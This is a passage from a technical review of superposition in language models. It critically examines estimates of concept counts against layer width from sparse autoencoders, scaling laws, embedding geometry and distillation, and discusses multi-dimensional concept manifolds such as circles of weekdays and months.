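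The rows from 16 million onwards are extrapolations, because the team lacked the compute to train the 16-million dictionary to convergence and left it out of the fit. The floor is also less certain than the measured errors, since it depends on the trend keeping the same form. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct everything, but they added the constant term because it made the formula fit much better.

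Part of the activations may be unstructured noise. In a test on random 768-dimensional vectors, doubling the dictionary size reduced the error by only about 3 percent, compared with about 16 percent for activations from GPT-2 small, which are also 768-dimensional. Over a realistic range of dictionary sizes, an error that shrinks this slowly would look constant.

Rare concepts could have a similar effect. Suppose there are a billion concepts, and the n-th most common one contributes a share of the variance proportional to 1/n. A perfect dictionary of the million most common concepts would then leave 32 percent of the variance unexplained, and one of the 16 million most common would leave 19 percent. So a large share can go unexplained even without noise. But this decline of 13 percentage points is about twice the decline in the fitted formula, so under these assumptions rare concepts can't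 be the whole explanation.

Some of the error comes from the encoder. Templeton and colleagues used a penalty that pushes the values of active latents too low, which is called shrinkage. The TopK design of the GPT-4 dictionaries avoids shrinkage but still leaves some encoder error. When Gao and colleagues kept the same active latents and recalculated their values for each input, reconstruction improved noticeably for both the TopK and penalty designs. The activations may also contain structure that a sparse sum of single directions describes badly, such as concepts that lie on a curve.

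The share of unexplained variance is a poor guide to how much of the model's behaviour a dictionary misses. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from the 16-million dictionary, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10 percent of the computation. But the dictionary preserved 98.2 percent of the performance on another common measure, which compares the damage with that from setting all the activations to zero. Zeroing the activations is so destructive that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison.

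### Effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a count that gives rarely used latents less weight. For each latent i, they add up its activations over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives a share pᵢ. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

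Four equally active latents give F = 4. If their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, F falls to about 3.4. The proposed measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. A value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons.

The researchers tested the measure on 100 toy networks with 20 concepts in five dimensions. Values calculated from sparse autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights. For the language model Pythia-70M, F was highest in the early MLP layers (the layers of neurons between attention steps) and lowest in the attention layers. In the layer where F peaked, 21,000 latents were active at least sometimes. The paper gives F for this layer as 5,600 in the text and 10,000 in a figure caption. According to the caption, 10,000 is 20 times the number of neurons, so 5,600 would be about 11 times.

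F also depends on how the researcher trains the SAE. Bereska and colleagues compare this to measuring a coastline, whose length grows as the ruler gets shorter. In a network with 64 neurons trained on a simple logical task, F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a penalty ten times weaker, F kept growing at every dictionary size they tried, and with a very strong penalty, most latents disappeared. They therefore recommend comparing networks under identical settings instead of relying on the absolute value of F. In these comparisons, F fell sharply when a small network switched from memorizing sums to applying a general rule, and dropout, which randomly disables neurons during training, reduced F by up to half.

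Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the fewest neurons that could encode the features without interference, but this interpretation is open to doubt. If two independent concepts have 99 percent and 1 percent of the total activation, F is 1.06, although storing both without overlap takes two dimensions. F measures how evenly the latents share the activity, so it can be far below the number of concepts. If the nth of a million concepts had a share proportional to 1/n, F would be about 11,000.

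### Whether the counts put a bound on m

The number of live latents would be a lower bound on m if each matched a different concept of the model. Splitting breaks this assumption, and latents that stand for combinations of concepts could inflate the count much further. For example, 5,000 concepts form 12.5 million pairs, slightly more than the number of live latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary. If every latent stood for a pair, those 12 million latents could come from fewer concepts than there are dimensions.

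Sonnet's latents look different, since many respond to a single recognisable thing, such as Rwanda or Rosalind Franklin. They also aren't just copies of neurons. Templeton and colleagues found that 82 percent of the latents in their smallest dictionary had a correlation of at most 0.3 with every neuron in the preceding layers. Written descriptions also predicted the activity of randomly chosen latents better than that of randomly chosen neurons. At a width of 12,000, a dimension gap above 1 requires only about one in a thousand live latents to match a distinct concept. That seems likely but hasn't been shown, because nobody has checked that many latents individually, and a good description alone doesn't establish that a latent's direction is a concept of the model.

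The evidence therefore favours a gap above 1 but doesn't give a strict lower bound or an order of magnitude for m. The number of live latents may be much larger than the number of separate concepts found so far, while the missing boroughs suggest that many concepts remain to be found. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total and thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of it.

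Board games allow a better check, because the rules supply a list of properties to look for. In work that Shi and colleagues review, Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries on the activations of a transformer that had learned chess from records of moves. They scored how well single latents, with a suitable threshold, detected properties of the board. The best dictionaries scored 0.48, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents recovered the properties of board games better than those with 4,096, even though measures that don't use the known properties, such as reconstruction, did not distinguish the two sizes.

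## Trained language models: estimates from width, embeddings and loss

The experimenter chooses the size of a learned dictionary, so that size is weak evidence about m. Researchers have also looked for the dimension gap in three quantities they can measure without labelling individual concepts: the rate at which a model's loss falls as its width increases, the overlap between its token embeddings, and the loss of narrower networks trained to imitate it.

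### Loss that falls as one over the width

Larger language models predict text better, and their loss falls along a regular curve called a neural scaling law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore attribute part of this curve to interference. When only concept j is active, with value 1, it adds a squared error of (aᵢ·aⱼ)² to the reading of another concept i. This error averages 1/d for random directions, and the minimum derived earlier is only slightly lower, about 1/d − 1/m when m is large.

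If interference causes most of the loss, doubling the width d should roughly halve the loss. But the minimum average squared overlap between m concept directions is about 1/d − 1/m, and the 1/m term is negligible when m is much larger than d. The curve of loss against width therefore contains almost no information about m. In 4,096 dimensions, the minimum is 0.000224 for 50,000 concepts, 0.000243 for a million and 0.000244 for a billion.

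Liu, Liu and Gore tested the prediction on the 2022 toy model with 10,240 concepts and widths d from 8 to 1,024, using weight decay to control the amount of superposition. With ordinary weight decay, the networks represented roughly the d most frequent concepts and did not represent the rest. The loss was close to 4/3 times the total frequency of the unrepresented concepts. If the i-th concept has a frequency proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, that total falls as d^(−(α−1)). At α = 1.2, doubling the width would reduce the loss by only 13 percent.

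Reversing the weight decay, so that it pushed every column of W towards length 1, made the networks represent all the concepts. The loss then fell roughly as 1/d for three very different frequency distributions, with fitted exponents of 1.01 (exponential), 1.0 (power law) and 0.89 (linear). Changing the average number of active concepts changed the size of the loss but not the exponent.

The exponent rose above 1 only when frequencies were very unequal, reaching about 2(α − 1) for α above 1.5. The proposed explanation is that about d²/2 frequent concepts spread out with squared overlaps near 1/d, while the rarer ones crowd together. This accounts for both exponents but not for which one applies. The trained networks followed the error that falls faster with width, although the slower one would dominate in wide networks if the two errors added up. Liu, Liu and Gore present the rule as an observation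 that they can't yet derive.

In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, the 1/d decline appeared only above the critical width of about k ln(m/k). If the same formula held for a language model whose loss falls as 1/d, it would limit m to a maximum that depends heavily on k. At a width of 768, m would have to be below about 220,000 if 100 concepts are active at once, and below about 230 million if 50 are.

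### Tokens in place of concepts

To compare the toy model with real ones, Liu, Liu and Gore measured four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They treated each token as a concept, so the number of concepts, m, is the vocabulary size. A token's direction is its row in the output matrix, which turns the final activation vector into a score for every possible next token. Pythia-410M, for example, has 50,304 tokens and 1,024 dimensions, or about 49 tokens per dimension.

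All the rows had clearly nonzero lengths, which the researchers took as evidence of strong superposition. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/d, although the data were too noisy to fit. Neither result is much evidence about concepts, because a model has to score every token, so training favors keeping every row, and the rows of an untrained random matrix would also have an average squared overlap of 1/d.

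The loss gives a more demanding test. Liu, Liu and Gore evaluated the models on four text collections and fitted

loss = C/d^β + constant

with the same C and β for all models and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of family and text. The fitted β was 0.91 ± 0.04. They also derived an exponent for Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling. Its parameter count grows as d^2.52 and its loss falls as the parameter count to the power −0.35, which together give 0.88 ± 0.06.

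Language models minimise cross-entropy instead of the toy model's squared error. Liu, Liu and Gore argue that when overlaps are small, the part of the cross-entropy that depends on width is proportional to their squares. Their calculation assumes that the final activation vector points exactly along the row of the correct token, so it leaves out errors made in earlier layers.

### Other explanations of the same curve

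Wider models are usually deeper too, so a fit based on width alone may include the effect of depth. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, separated the two effects using about 200 Chinchilla measurements. The loss fell with width to the power −0.98 ± 0.08 and with depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3. They note that most open model families don't vary enough in both width and depth to do this.

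Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, went further and fixed both exponents at 1, fitting only the coefficients. The formula matched the Chinchilla data well. The Pythia models covered too small a range for a firm conclusion about width and depth. In a third family, Farseer, width and depth grow in fixed proportion, so their effects can't be separated using its data.

These fits make a 1/d term more credible, but they don't identify its cause. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) describes a "variance-limited" regime in which the remaining loss can fall as 1/d without any superposition, provided only that networks approach a well-behaved limit as they get wider. A 1/d term also arises if d units perform the same task with independent errors, because the variance of their average is proportional to 1/d. Liu, Liu and Gore reply that these explanations apply mainly to networks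 that are large relative to their data or task, whereas language models have far more to represent than they have dimensions, but here they are assuming the large gap between concept count and dimension that the loss curve is supposed to support.

An older, more widely held view is that the curve comes from the data. If skills or facts have power-law frequencies and a model learns the common ones first, its loss also follows a power law, but with an exponent that depends on the data. Liu and Gore suggest this may describe early training, when the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens.

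Varying the amount of interference at a fixed width could help decide between these explanations. Liu, Liu and Gore did this in the toy model, where stronger superposition gave a lower loss at the same width, but they didn't do it in language models. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the output matrix but don't identify what makes the whole network's loss fall.

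### Token embeddings and tolerated overlap

Instead of the loss, Alexander Guha started from the geometry of a model's token embeddings. These are the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and they have the same width as the residual stream. *Representational Capacity* uses them to estimate the largest overlap μ that a model tolerates between unrelated directions. Guha calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings and set

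μ = mean + 2 × standard deviation

The idea is that pairs above this threshold are mostly related tokens, such as "cat" and "cats", while pairs below it overlap only incidentally.

Of the 45 models Guha lists, 31 have a threshold below 0.1 and the other 14 have one above 0.2. Nearly all of those 14 use the same matrix for input and output. Their average similarity is well above zero, which Guha takes as evidence that their embeddings don't use superposition. This doesn't follow, because concepts can remain readable even when their writing directions are very similar, as in the earlier example from Garg and colleagues.

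To turn μ into a number of directions, Guha used an optimizer to spread out sets of 2,000 to 32,000 unit vectors in 32 to 4,096 dimensions and recorded the largest overlap that remained. The results fit the formula

μ = √(C ln(m/d)/d), or equivalently m = d exp(dμ²/C)

with C = 1.293 and an average error of 7.9 percent. With ln(m) in place of ln(m/d), the average error was 975 percent. Using the ratio makes sense because d directions can be exactly perpendicular, and the formula then gives μ = 0. A version with four fitted constants,

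μ = √(C ln(mᵃ/d)ᵇ/dᶜ)

reduced the error to 5.4 percent. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions and a threshold of 0.0645, for which this version gives 40 million directions.

### Testing the figure of 40 million

The two formulas fit the data almost equally well, but for Llama 2 7B the one with a single constant gives about 2.2 billion directions, 54 times the other's estimate of about 40 million. Both figures are extrapolations, and even the smaller is about 1,250 times the size of the largest set Guha optimized, which had 32,000 vectors.

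The polynomial construction described earlier exceeds this estimate, which Guha describes as an upper bound. Polynomials of degree at most 4 give 64⁵ (about 1.07 billion) directions in 4,096 dimensions, with no overlap above 4/64 (0.0625). That is 27 times the estimate, at a slightly stricter tolerance. The estimate comes from a curve fitted to the optimizer's arrangements, which were good but not the best possible, so it can't establish an upper bound.

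A more basic problem is that the packing formula applies to sets in which no pair exceeds the threshold. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 2.3 percent of values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens, which form 512 million pairs, so roughly 12 million pairs would exceed the threshold.

The overlaps between random directions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, so the threshold is 2/√d however many directions there are. In 4,096 dimensions the threshold is 0.031, and either formula gives about 90,000 directions. The estimate would be the same for a thousand random directions as for a billion, so the method can't count the directions in a set.

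The mismatch also undermines Guha's finding that training packs embeddings more tightly than chance. Guha's formula for random vectors allows only 277 directions at an overlap of 0.0645, the threshold for Llama 2 7B's 32,000 token embeddings. But the formula applies to the largest overlap, which would be about 0.09 for 32,000 random directions. The same threshold measure would give 0.031 for those random directions, about half the value for Llama 2 7B, so the trained embeddings overlap more than random ones.

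Guha also found that wider models tend to have lower thresholds, and suggested that the extra width goes more toward reducing interference than adding capacity. But the threshold for random directions also falls with width. The measured threshold is 1.4 times the random value in TinyLlama, which has 2,048 dimensions, and 3.1 times in Llama 3.1 405B, which has 16,384, so the wider of these two models has more overlap relative to chance.

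The estimates are also very sensitive to the threshold. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both have 8,192 dimensions, but their thresholds of 0.100 and 0.044 lead to estimates of 8 × 10¹⁵ and 44 million directions, respectively. Guha warns that the absolute values are unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models, but the first estimate is almost 200 million times the second, which makes even the comparisons doubtful. Guha also acknowledges that the tolerance in later layers may differ from the tolerance at the input.

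### Imitating a model with narrower networks

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, looked for the gap in the performance of compressed models. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Small students usually stop improving before they match the teacher. Sarkar and Deka propose that a narrow student lacks room for all the teacher's concepts. If each concept is active with probability p, they allow a layer at most

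g = 1/(p ln(1/p))

concepts per dimension. Since k = pm, holding all m concepts takes a width of

d* = m/g = k ln(m/k)

which is the same expression as the critical width in the toy model. A narrower student should keep the most important concepts, and its lowest achievable loss should be the total importance of the others.

The teacher was Pythia-410M, with a width of 1,024. Sarkar and Deka trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 latents to count its concepts. At layer 12, 28,665 latents were active on more than one token in 100,000, and an average of 218 were active at once. These values give a critical width of 1,065.

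The number of live latents is 87 percent of the dictionary size, which the researchers chose, and they tried only one size. The critical width depends more on k, the average number of active latents, which the sparsity penalty controls. It would be 1,216 with twice as many live latents and the same k, and 608 with half the k and the same number of live latents. The paper gives k for layer 8 as 7,400 in one place and 235 in another. Using 7,400 would raise that layer's critical width from 1,147 to about 10,600.

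Sarkar and Deka take the teacher's width of 1,024, which is below the 1,065 their formula requires, as a sign that the teacher itself is in superposition. But if the formula were a true limit, the teacher could hold only 27,568 concepts, 1,097 fewer than they counted in its activations. The two widths differ by only 4 percent, and the constant in front of k ln(m/k) is uncertain by much more than that. The explicit compressed-sensing guarantee given earlier, 2k ln(m/k) + 5k/4, would require about 2,400 dimensions for the same m and k.

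### How well the predictions fit

Sarkar and Deka first tested their formula on 48 versions of the 2022 toy model. They report a median accuracy above 93 percent, but also an average percentage error of 93.9 percent. A few very large errors could account for the difference, but Sarkar and Deka don't explain it. Predicted and measured losses have a correlation of 0.93, so the formula orders the cases well, but its values could still be wrong.

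A simpler formula with one concept per dimension had an R² of −0.04, worse than always guessing the average. In discussing the negative R², Sarkar and Deka say the predictions are systematically too high and form an upper bound. If this applies to their main formula, as their later correction suggests, it contradicts their theorem, in which the same quantity is a lower bound on the loss.

They then trained five students with the same depth as Pythia-410M:

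| Student width | Predicted loss, relative to width 128 | Measured loss, relative to width 128 | Measured loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.44 | 0.586 |

Wider students did better, as predicted, but the loss fell much less than the formula implies. Multiplying the predictions by a constant gave an R² of −1.98. Adding a second constant, for loss that doesn't depend on width, raised it to 0.993. A high R² is easy to obtain with two fitted constants and five points that decline smoothly. A curve of the form a/d + b, which uses nothing from the autoencoder, reaches 0.98 on the same points.

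The widest student has the same width and depth as its teacher, so it should have room for the same concepts, yet its loss is 0.586. Sarkar and Deka attribute only 0.1 percent of this loss to missing concepts. Insufficient training is a plausible cause of much of the rest. The students were trained on about 490 million tokens, less than 0.2 percent of the teacher's nearly 300 billion. Training the narrowest student for a third longer reduced its loss by 2.8 percent, so the measured losses weren't yet true floors.

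Linear probes, however, could still detect broad concepts in narrow students. Sarkar and Deka tested six such concepts in the teacher and in three of the students. At a width of 128, probes identified French text with 98.9 percent accuracy, compared with 99.4 percent in the teacher. Accuracy for sports fell from 96.5 to 94.1 percent, while accuracy for code rose from 84.0 to 86.9 percent. With only 800 test examples per concept, most of the changes could be noise.

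According to the formula, a student of width 128 loses 25,219 of the teacher's 28,665 concepts. Sarkar and Deka reconcile this with the probe results by suggesting that hundreds of latents support each broad concept and that the student loses mainly fine details. This is possible, but they didn't probe for any fine-grained concepts. Six broad concepts fit easily into 128 dimensions without superposition, so their presence in the student doesn't test the predicted capacity.

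### Comparing the three estimates

Each method produces a ratio that looks like a dimension gap, but the numerators count different things:

| Source | Model | Width (d) | Number counted | Ratio to d | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Liu and Gore | Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 50,304 | 49 | Tokens in the vocabulary |
| Guha | Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 40 million | 9,700 | Estimated room for directions at an assumed overlap |
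| Sarkar and Deka | Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 28,665 | 28 | Live latents in a dictionary of 32,768 |

The first and third ratios describe the same model and look similar, but the first reflects the vocabulary size the designers chose and the third reflects the dictionary size the experimenters chose. The second ratio describes what might fit in the model, not what the model has learned.

The measurements behind these figures also depend only weakly on m, if at all. If Pythia-410M had a billion concepts instead of a million, the minimum average squared overlap would rise by about 0.1 percent. Guha's threshold wouldn't change for random directions. With k fixed at 218, Sarkar and Deka's critical width would grow from about 1,840 to 3,350, a factor of 1.8, smaller than the uncertainty in the formula's constant.

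## Trained language models: concepts that take up more than one direction

To use the ratio m/d, we have to be able to count concepts. This is simple if each concept has one direction and one value, as in the standard model h = Az, but some properties don't fit this form. For example, to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a language model has to track how many characters the current line contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents counts from 1 to 150 along a curve that winds through about six dimensions. In a dictionary with 10 million latents, ten latents cover this curve.

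The gap between concept count and dimension depends on what counts as a concept. For the same activations in these six dimensions, treating each of the 150 character counts as a concept gives 25 concepts per dimension, treating each latent as a concept gives 1.7, and treating character count as a single concept gives 1/6.

One can extend the standard model to allow for such concepts:

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + Vₘfₘ

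Here fᵢ is a list of sᵢ numbers instead of one, and Vᵢ has sᵢ columns. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) say in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that superposition arises when s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ exceeds d. A layer with 4,000 dimensions and 2,000 three-dimensional concepts would then be in superposition, although m/d is only 0.5. When a concept's values lie on a curve or surface, as the character counts do, researchers call that curve or surface a concept manifold.

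### Circles of days and months

Any two ordinary concepts could be counted as one two-dimensional concept, so multidimensional concepts need a stricter definition. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a concept reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and dog breeds that each have their own direction would never be active together. Points spread around a circle are not reducible. Knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values, so the coordinates are not independent, and no line runs through most of the points.

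Real activations rarely meet such a definition exactly, so the researchers used two scores. One is the smallest mutual information between the coordinates across all rotations. The other is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a line.

To find candidates, they grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, three groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the two scores combined. Days and months also formed circles in the language model Mistral 7B.

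Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. They then moved the activation for the named day to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended on the angle.

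But finding a circle in the activations does not show how a model calculates. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. The month circle is present where the prompt names August, but not where the model does the addition. When they copied the internal sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually answered February. These results don't conflict with the earlier interventions, which changed the month that went into the calculation. The sum is also multi-dimensional, since the model stores it partly as positions on circles with periods of 5 and 10.

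Engels and colleagues didn't know why they found so few interpretable cases, but their grouping method may have missed some. Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping latents for colours, days and temperature, and found that cosine similarity failed to put latents for the same concept together. Grouping them using statistics on which latents are active together worked much better, though the comparison used only three latents per concept.

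### Why a model would use a curve

If 150 counts were represented along a single direction, neighbouring values would be hard to tell apart unless the largest activations were enormous. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable using only six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count and found that six dimensions held 95 percent of the variation between the averages. Changing the activation within those six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line.

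The extra dimensions also help with the calculation. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with a similar curve for the line width, with a small offset. The inner product of points on the two curves is then largest when the line of text is nearly full. If each quantity were encoded along a single direction, their product would grow with both.

A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a successful probe doesn't show that a concept takes up only one direction.

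Squeezing a curve into few dimensions makes distant values overlap. As a simplified example, place points around a circle and describe each by five equally weighted coordinates: a constant, and the sine and cosine of its angle and of twice its angle. Two points an angle θ apart then have a cosine similarity of

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5

The overlap is 1 at 0°, 0 at 72°, −0.25 at 108° and 0.2 at 180°. Gurnee and colleagues found the same alternation between positive and negative overlaps in Claude, and note that one can view it as interference between separate concepts.

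### How one curve fills a dictionary

Suppose a concept's values lie on a circle of radius 1, and a sparse autoencoder has n latents evenly spaced around it. Any point is a positive combination of its two nearest latents, so four latents are enough for perfect reconstruction. But the sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of the latent values, averages

λ tan(π/n)/(π/n)

The average sparsity penalty is 1.27λ with four latents, 1.05λ with eight and 1.006λ with 24. Adding latents therefore lowers the autoencoder's loss, even though the circle has only two dimensions and four latents already reconstruct it perfectly.

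Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on such a circle and found that the loss fell slightly as dozens of latents divided up the circle. They then asked how a dictionary should split its latents between a common manifold and rare concepts. An extra latent goes wherever it lowers the total loss most. If the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^(−1.5), the circle is the most common concept, and λ = 0.1, the formula above implies that a dictionary of a million latents should assign about 900 to the circle.

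A surface with more dimensions can absorb far more. If its loss falls as n^(−β), latent n lowers the loss by about βn^(−(1+β)), and the balance with the rarest included concept is at

βn^(−(1+β)) = i^(−1.5)

Michaud and colleagues measured a β of roughly 0.05 for spheres with six to eight dimensions. At that value, a dictionary of 100 million latents would use about 97 million of them on the surface. In one of their simulations, a dictionary of this size likewise learned only 3 million concepts.

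They also found evidence against this outcome. When the strength of the concept varied as well as its position, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, probably because a latent's threshold can't pick out the same arc at every strength. Real concepts vary in strength. In the groups that Engels and colleagues found, the main direction of variation was usually the radius of the circle, which makes the shape closer to a cone.

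Published dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B contained few latents with nearly identical directions. If 24 latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.97, so finely divided circles can't be common in these dictionaries. This check is weaker for higher-dimensional surfaces, because even with ten thousand random directions in eight dimensions, the cosine similarity between nearest neighbours would typically be only about 0.94.

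Bhalla and colleagues used five autoencoder designs to study known concept manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B. Reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than the manifold had dimensions. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Many latents covered overlapping parts of a manifold, so the number of latents assigned to it is not even a count of its distinct regions.

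### Dictionaries made of blocks

If a concept can occupy several dimensions, a dictionary could use small groups of directions as its units. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) did this for vision models with block-sparse featurizers, which divide the latents into blocks of fixed size. Two of the three versions keep only the blocks whose activation vectors have the largest norms. The values inside an active block can vary freely. On artificial data with known manifolds, single blocks recovered 93 to 97 percent of the variance of each concept's contribution, compared with about 53 percent for a standard sparse autoencoder.

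Fel and colleagues also measured how many dimensions each block used on the image model DINOv3. The average settled near three, even when each block could use up to 16. Blocks of two to four dimensions also gave the shortest total description of the activations, partly because fewer active units have to be specified. Specifying 4 active blocks out of 256 takes 27 bits, compared with 86 bits for 12 active latents out of 768.

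The figure of three probably understates how many directions concepts take up. It is a stable rank, the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, so weaker directions add little to it. For example, one block in the older image model InceptionV1 represented the orientation of curves, which earlier work had divided among many neurons and latents. Three planes held 59, 18 and 12 percent of this block's variance. If each plane's variance is split evenly between its two directions, the stable rank is 1/0.295, or about 3.4, although it takes all six dimensions of the three planes to hold 89 percent of the variance.

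The number of blocks is not a reliable count of concepts either. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested the method on 128 artificial concepts, half of them straight lines and half curved. Blocks reached an average R² of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for single latents and at most 0.65 for latents grouped after training. But some concepts split between two blocks, even with exactly 128 blocks, and sometimes three straight concepts shared a block. Mixing block sizes didn't help, because a concept stayed with whichever block captured it early in training.

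*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) also cautions that dividing a dictionary into blocks doesn't ensure that training gathers each concept into a single block. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a penalty that lets each block shrink to the dimension of its concept, which would at least remove the need to choose one size for all blocks.

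### The argument from the arrangement of directions

Multi-dimensional concepts raise a broader objection to superposition. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* starts with a thought experiment in which we have a perfect dictionary that clearly describes every latent and when it is active. If superposition were a complete explanation, any other set of nearly perpendicular directions would serve the model equally well. But the weekdays lie in order around a circle, related latents form clusters, and the latents that split off from a general one stay close to it. Superposition explains overlap by a shortage of dimensions, which doesn't explain why the overlaps follow meaning.

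One reply is that the hypothesis never required concepts to be independent. In the word-based networks of Prieto and colleagues, correlations alone produced clusters and a circle of months. A circle is therefore compatible with either twelve separate concepts or a single concept that takes up more than one direction.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains the shape mathematically. Word embeddings largely encode the main eigenvectors of a matrix that records how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. For the names of months, the entries depend mostly on how far apart the two months are, so each row is a shifted copy of the row above. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are sines and cosines, and the strongest pair forms a circle. If the entries shrink by a factor of e for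 every three months of separation, the circle holds 56 percent of the variance and the next pair, which completes two cycles a year, holds 19 percent. The weaker pairs produce the ripples seen in language models.

The months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate width even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words vary with the season and those words preserve the circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including those that arrange musical chords in the circle of fifths.

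Apollo Research anticipated that people might offer correlations as an explanation, but doubted that a huge table of them would count as understanding. The theory of Karkada and colleagues partly answers this objection, because it replaces the 66 correlations between pairs of months with one function of the interval between them. The theory explains where the arrangement comes from, but not whether the model uses it. Claude's attention heads do use the arrangement of character counts, since they rotate one curve onto another, which works only if the counts are in order. When a model uses the arrangement of a concept's values in this way, a list of latents and their meanings leaves out part of the mechanism.

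### Choosing between the descriptions

A hierarchy of directions could explain why related latents lie close together. For example, "golden retriever" could be "dog" plus a further component. But as Apollo Research points out, a hierarchy doesn't explain circles, such as the months of the year, because nothing in a tree structure would put December next to January.

Treating a manifold as one concept describes ordered quantities better, but it probably wouldn't close the dimension gap. If every concept in Claude 3 Sonnet resembled the character count, with ten latents and six dimensions, the 12 million live latents in its largest dictionary would represent 1.2 million concepts. Together these would need 7.2 million dimensions, still 600 times the guessed width of 12,000. Closing the gap would take thousands of latents per concept. This is possible for high-dimensional surfaces, but nobody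 has observed it in a language model.

Separate directions are still a useful approximation for many purposes. Ten latents reproduce Claude's curve closely, with slight kinks, and Gurnee and colleagues first found the mechanism through them. But this description replaces one simple rotation with many interactions between latents.

Training dictionaries of increasing size on the same activations would help distinguish these descriptions. For each group of latents that are active together or in succession, one would compare the number of latents with the number of dimensions they span. Each new subconcept in a hierarchy should add a direction, whereas the number of latents on a manifold can grow without adding dimensions.

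An intervention could then test how the model uses the group. On an evenly spaced circle of weekdays, the Monday and Wednesday directions add up to a vector that points towards Tuesday. The test would add both latents' full directions, including any components outside the circle's plane, to an activation and ask the model which day comes two days later. If the model uses the days as separate concepts, the probabilities of Wednesday and Friday should both rise. If it uses a single position on the circle, it should answer Thursday.

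## Probes and interventions: reading and changing single concepts

We can use a set of labelled requests to train a linear probe that detects harmful ones from a layer's activations, without knowing how many other concepts the layer holds. But when the layer has many overlapping directions, the probe may respond to something other than harm, and changing the activations along the probe's direction may alter other concepts too.

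### Six claims about a concept

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims about a concept, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Supporting test |
|---|---|
| The layer encodes the concept | Some decoder predicts the concept better than a guess that ignores h |
| A stated kind of decoder can read it | A decoder of that kind reaches a chosen accuracy, such as an R² of 0.9 |
| Its direction is known | A method recovers the direction from activations, up to sign and scale |
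| A reconstruction can replace the activations | The model behaves the same when the reconstruction takes the place of h |
| The model uses the concept | Changing the concept in h changes behaviour through the expected pathway |
| An account of the concept explains the computation | The account predicts the effects of changes that it was not fitted to |

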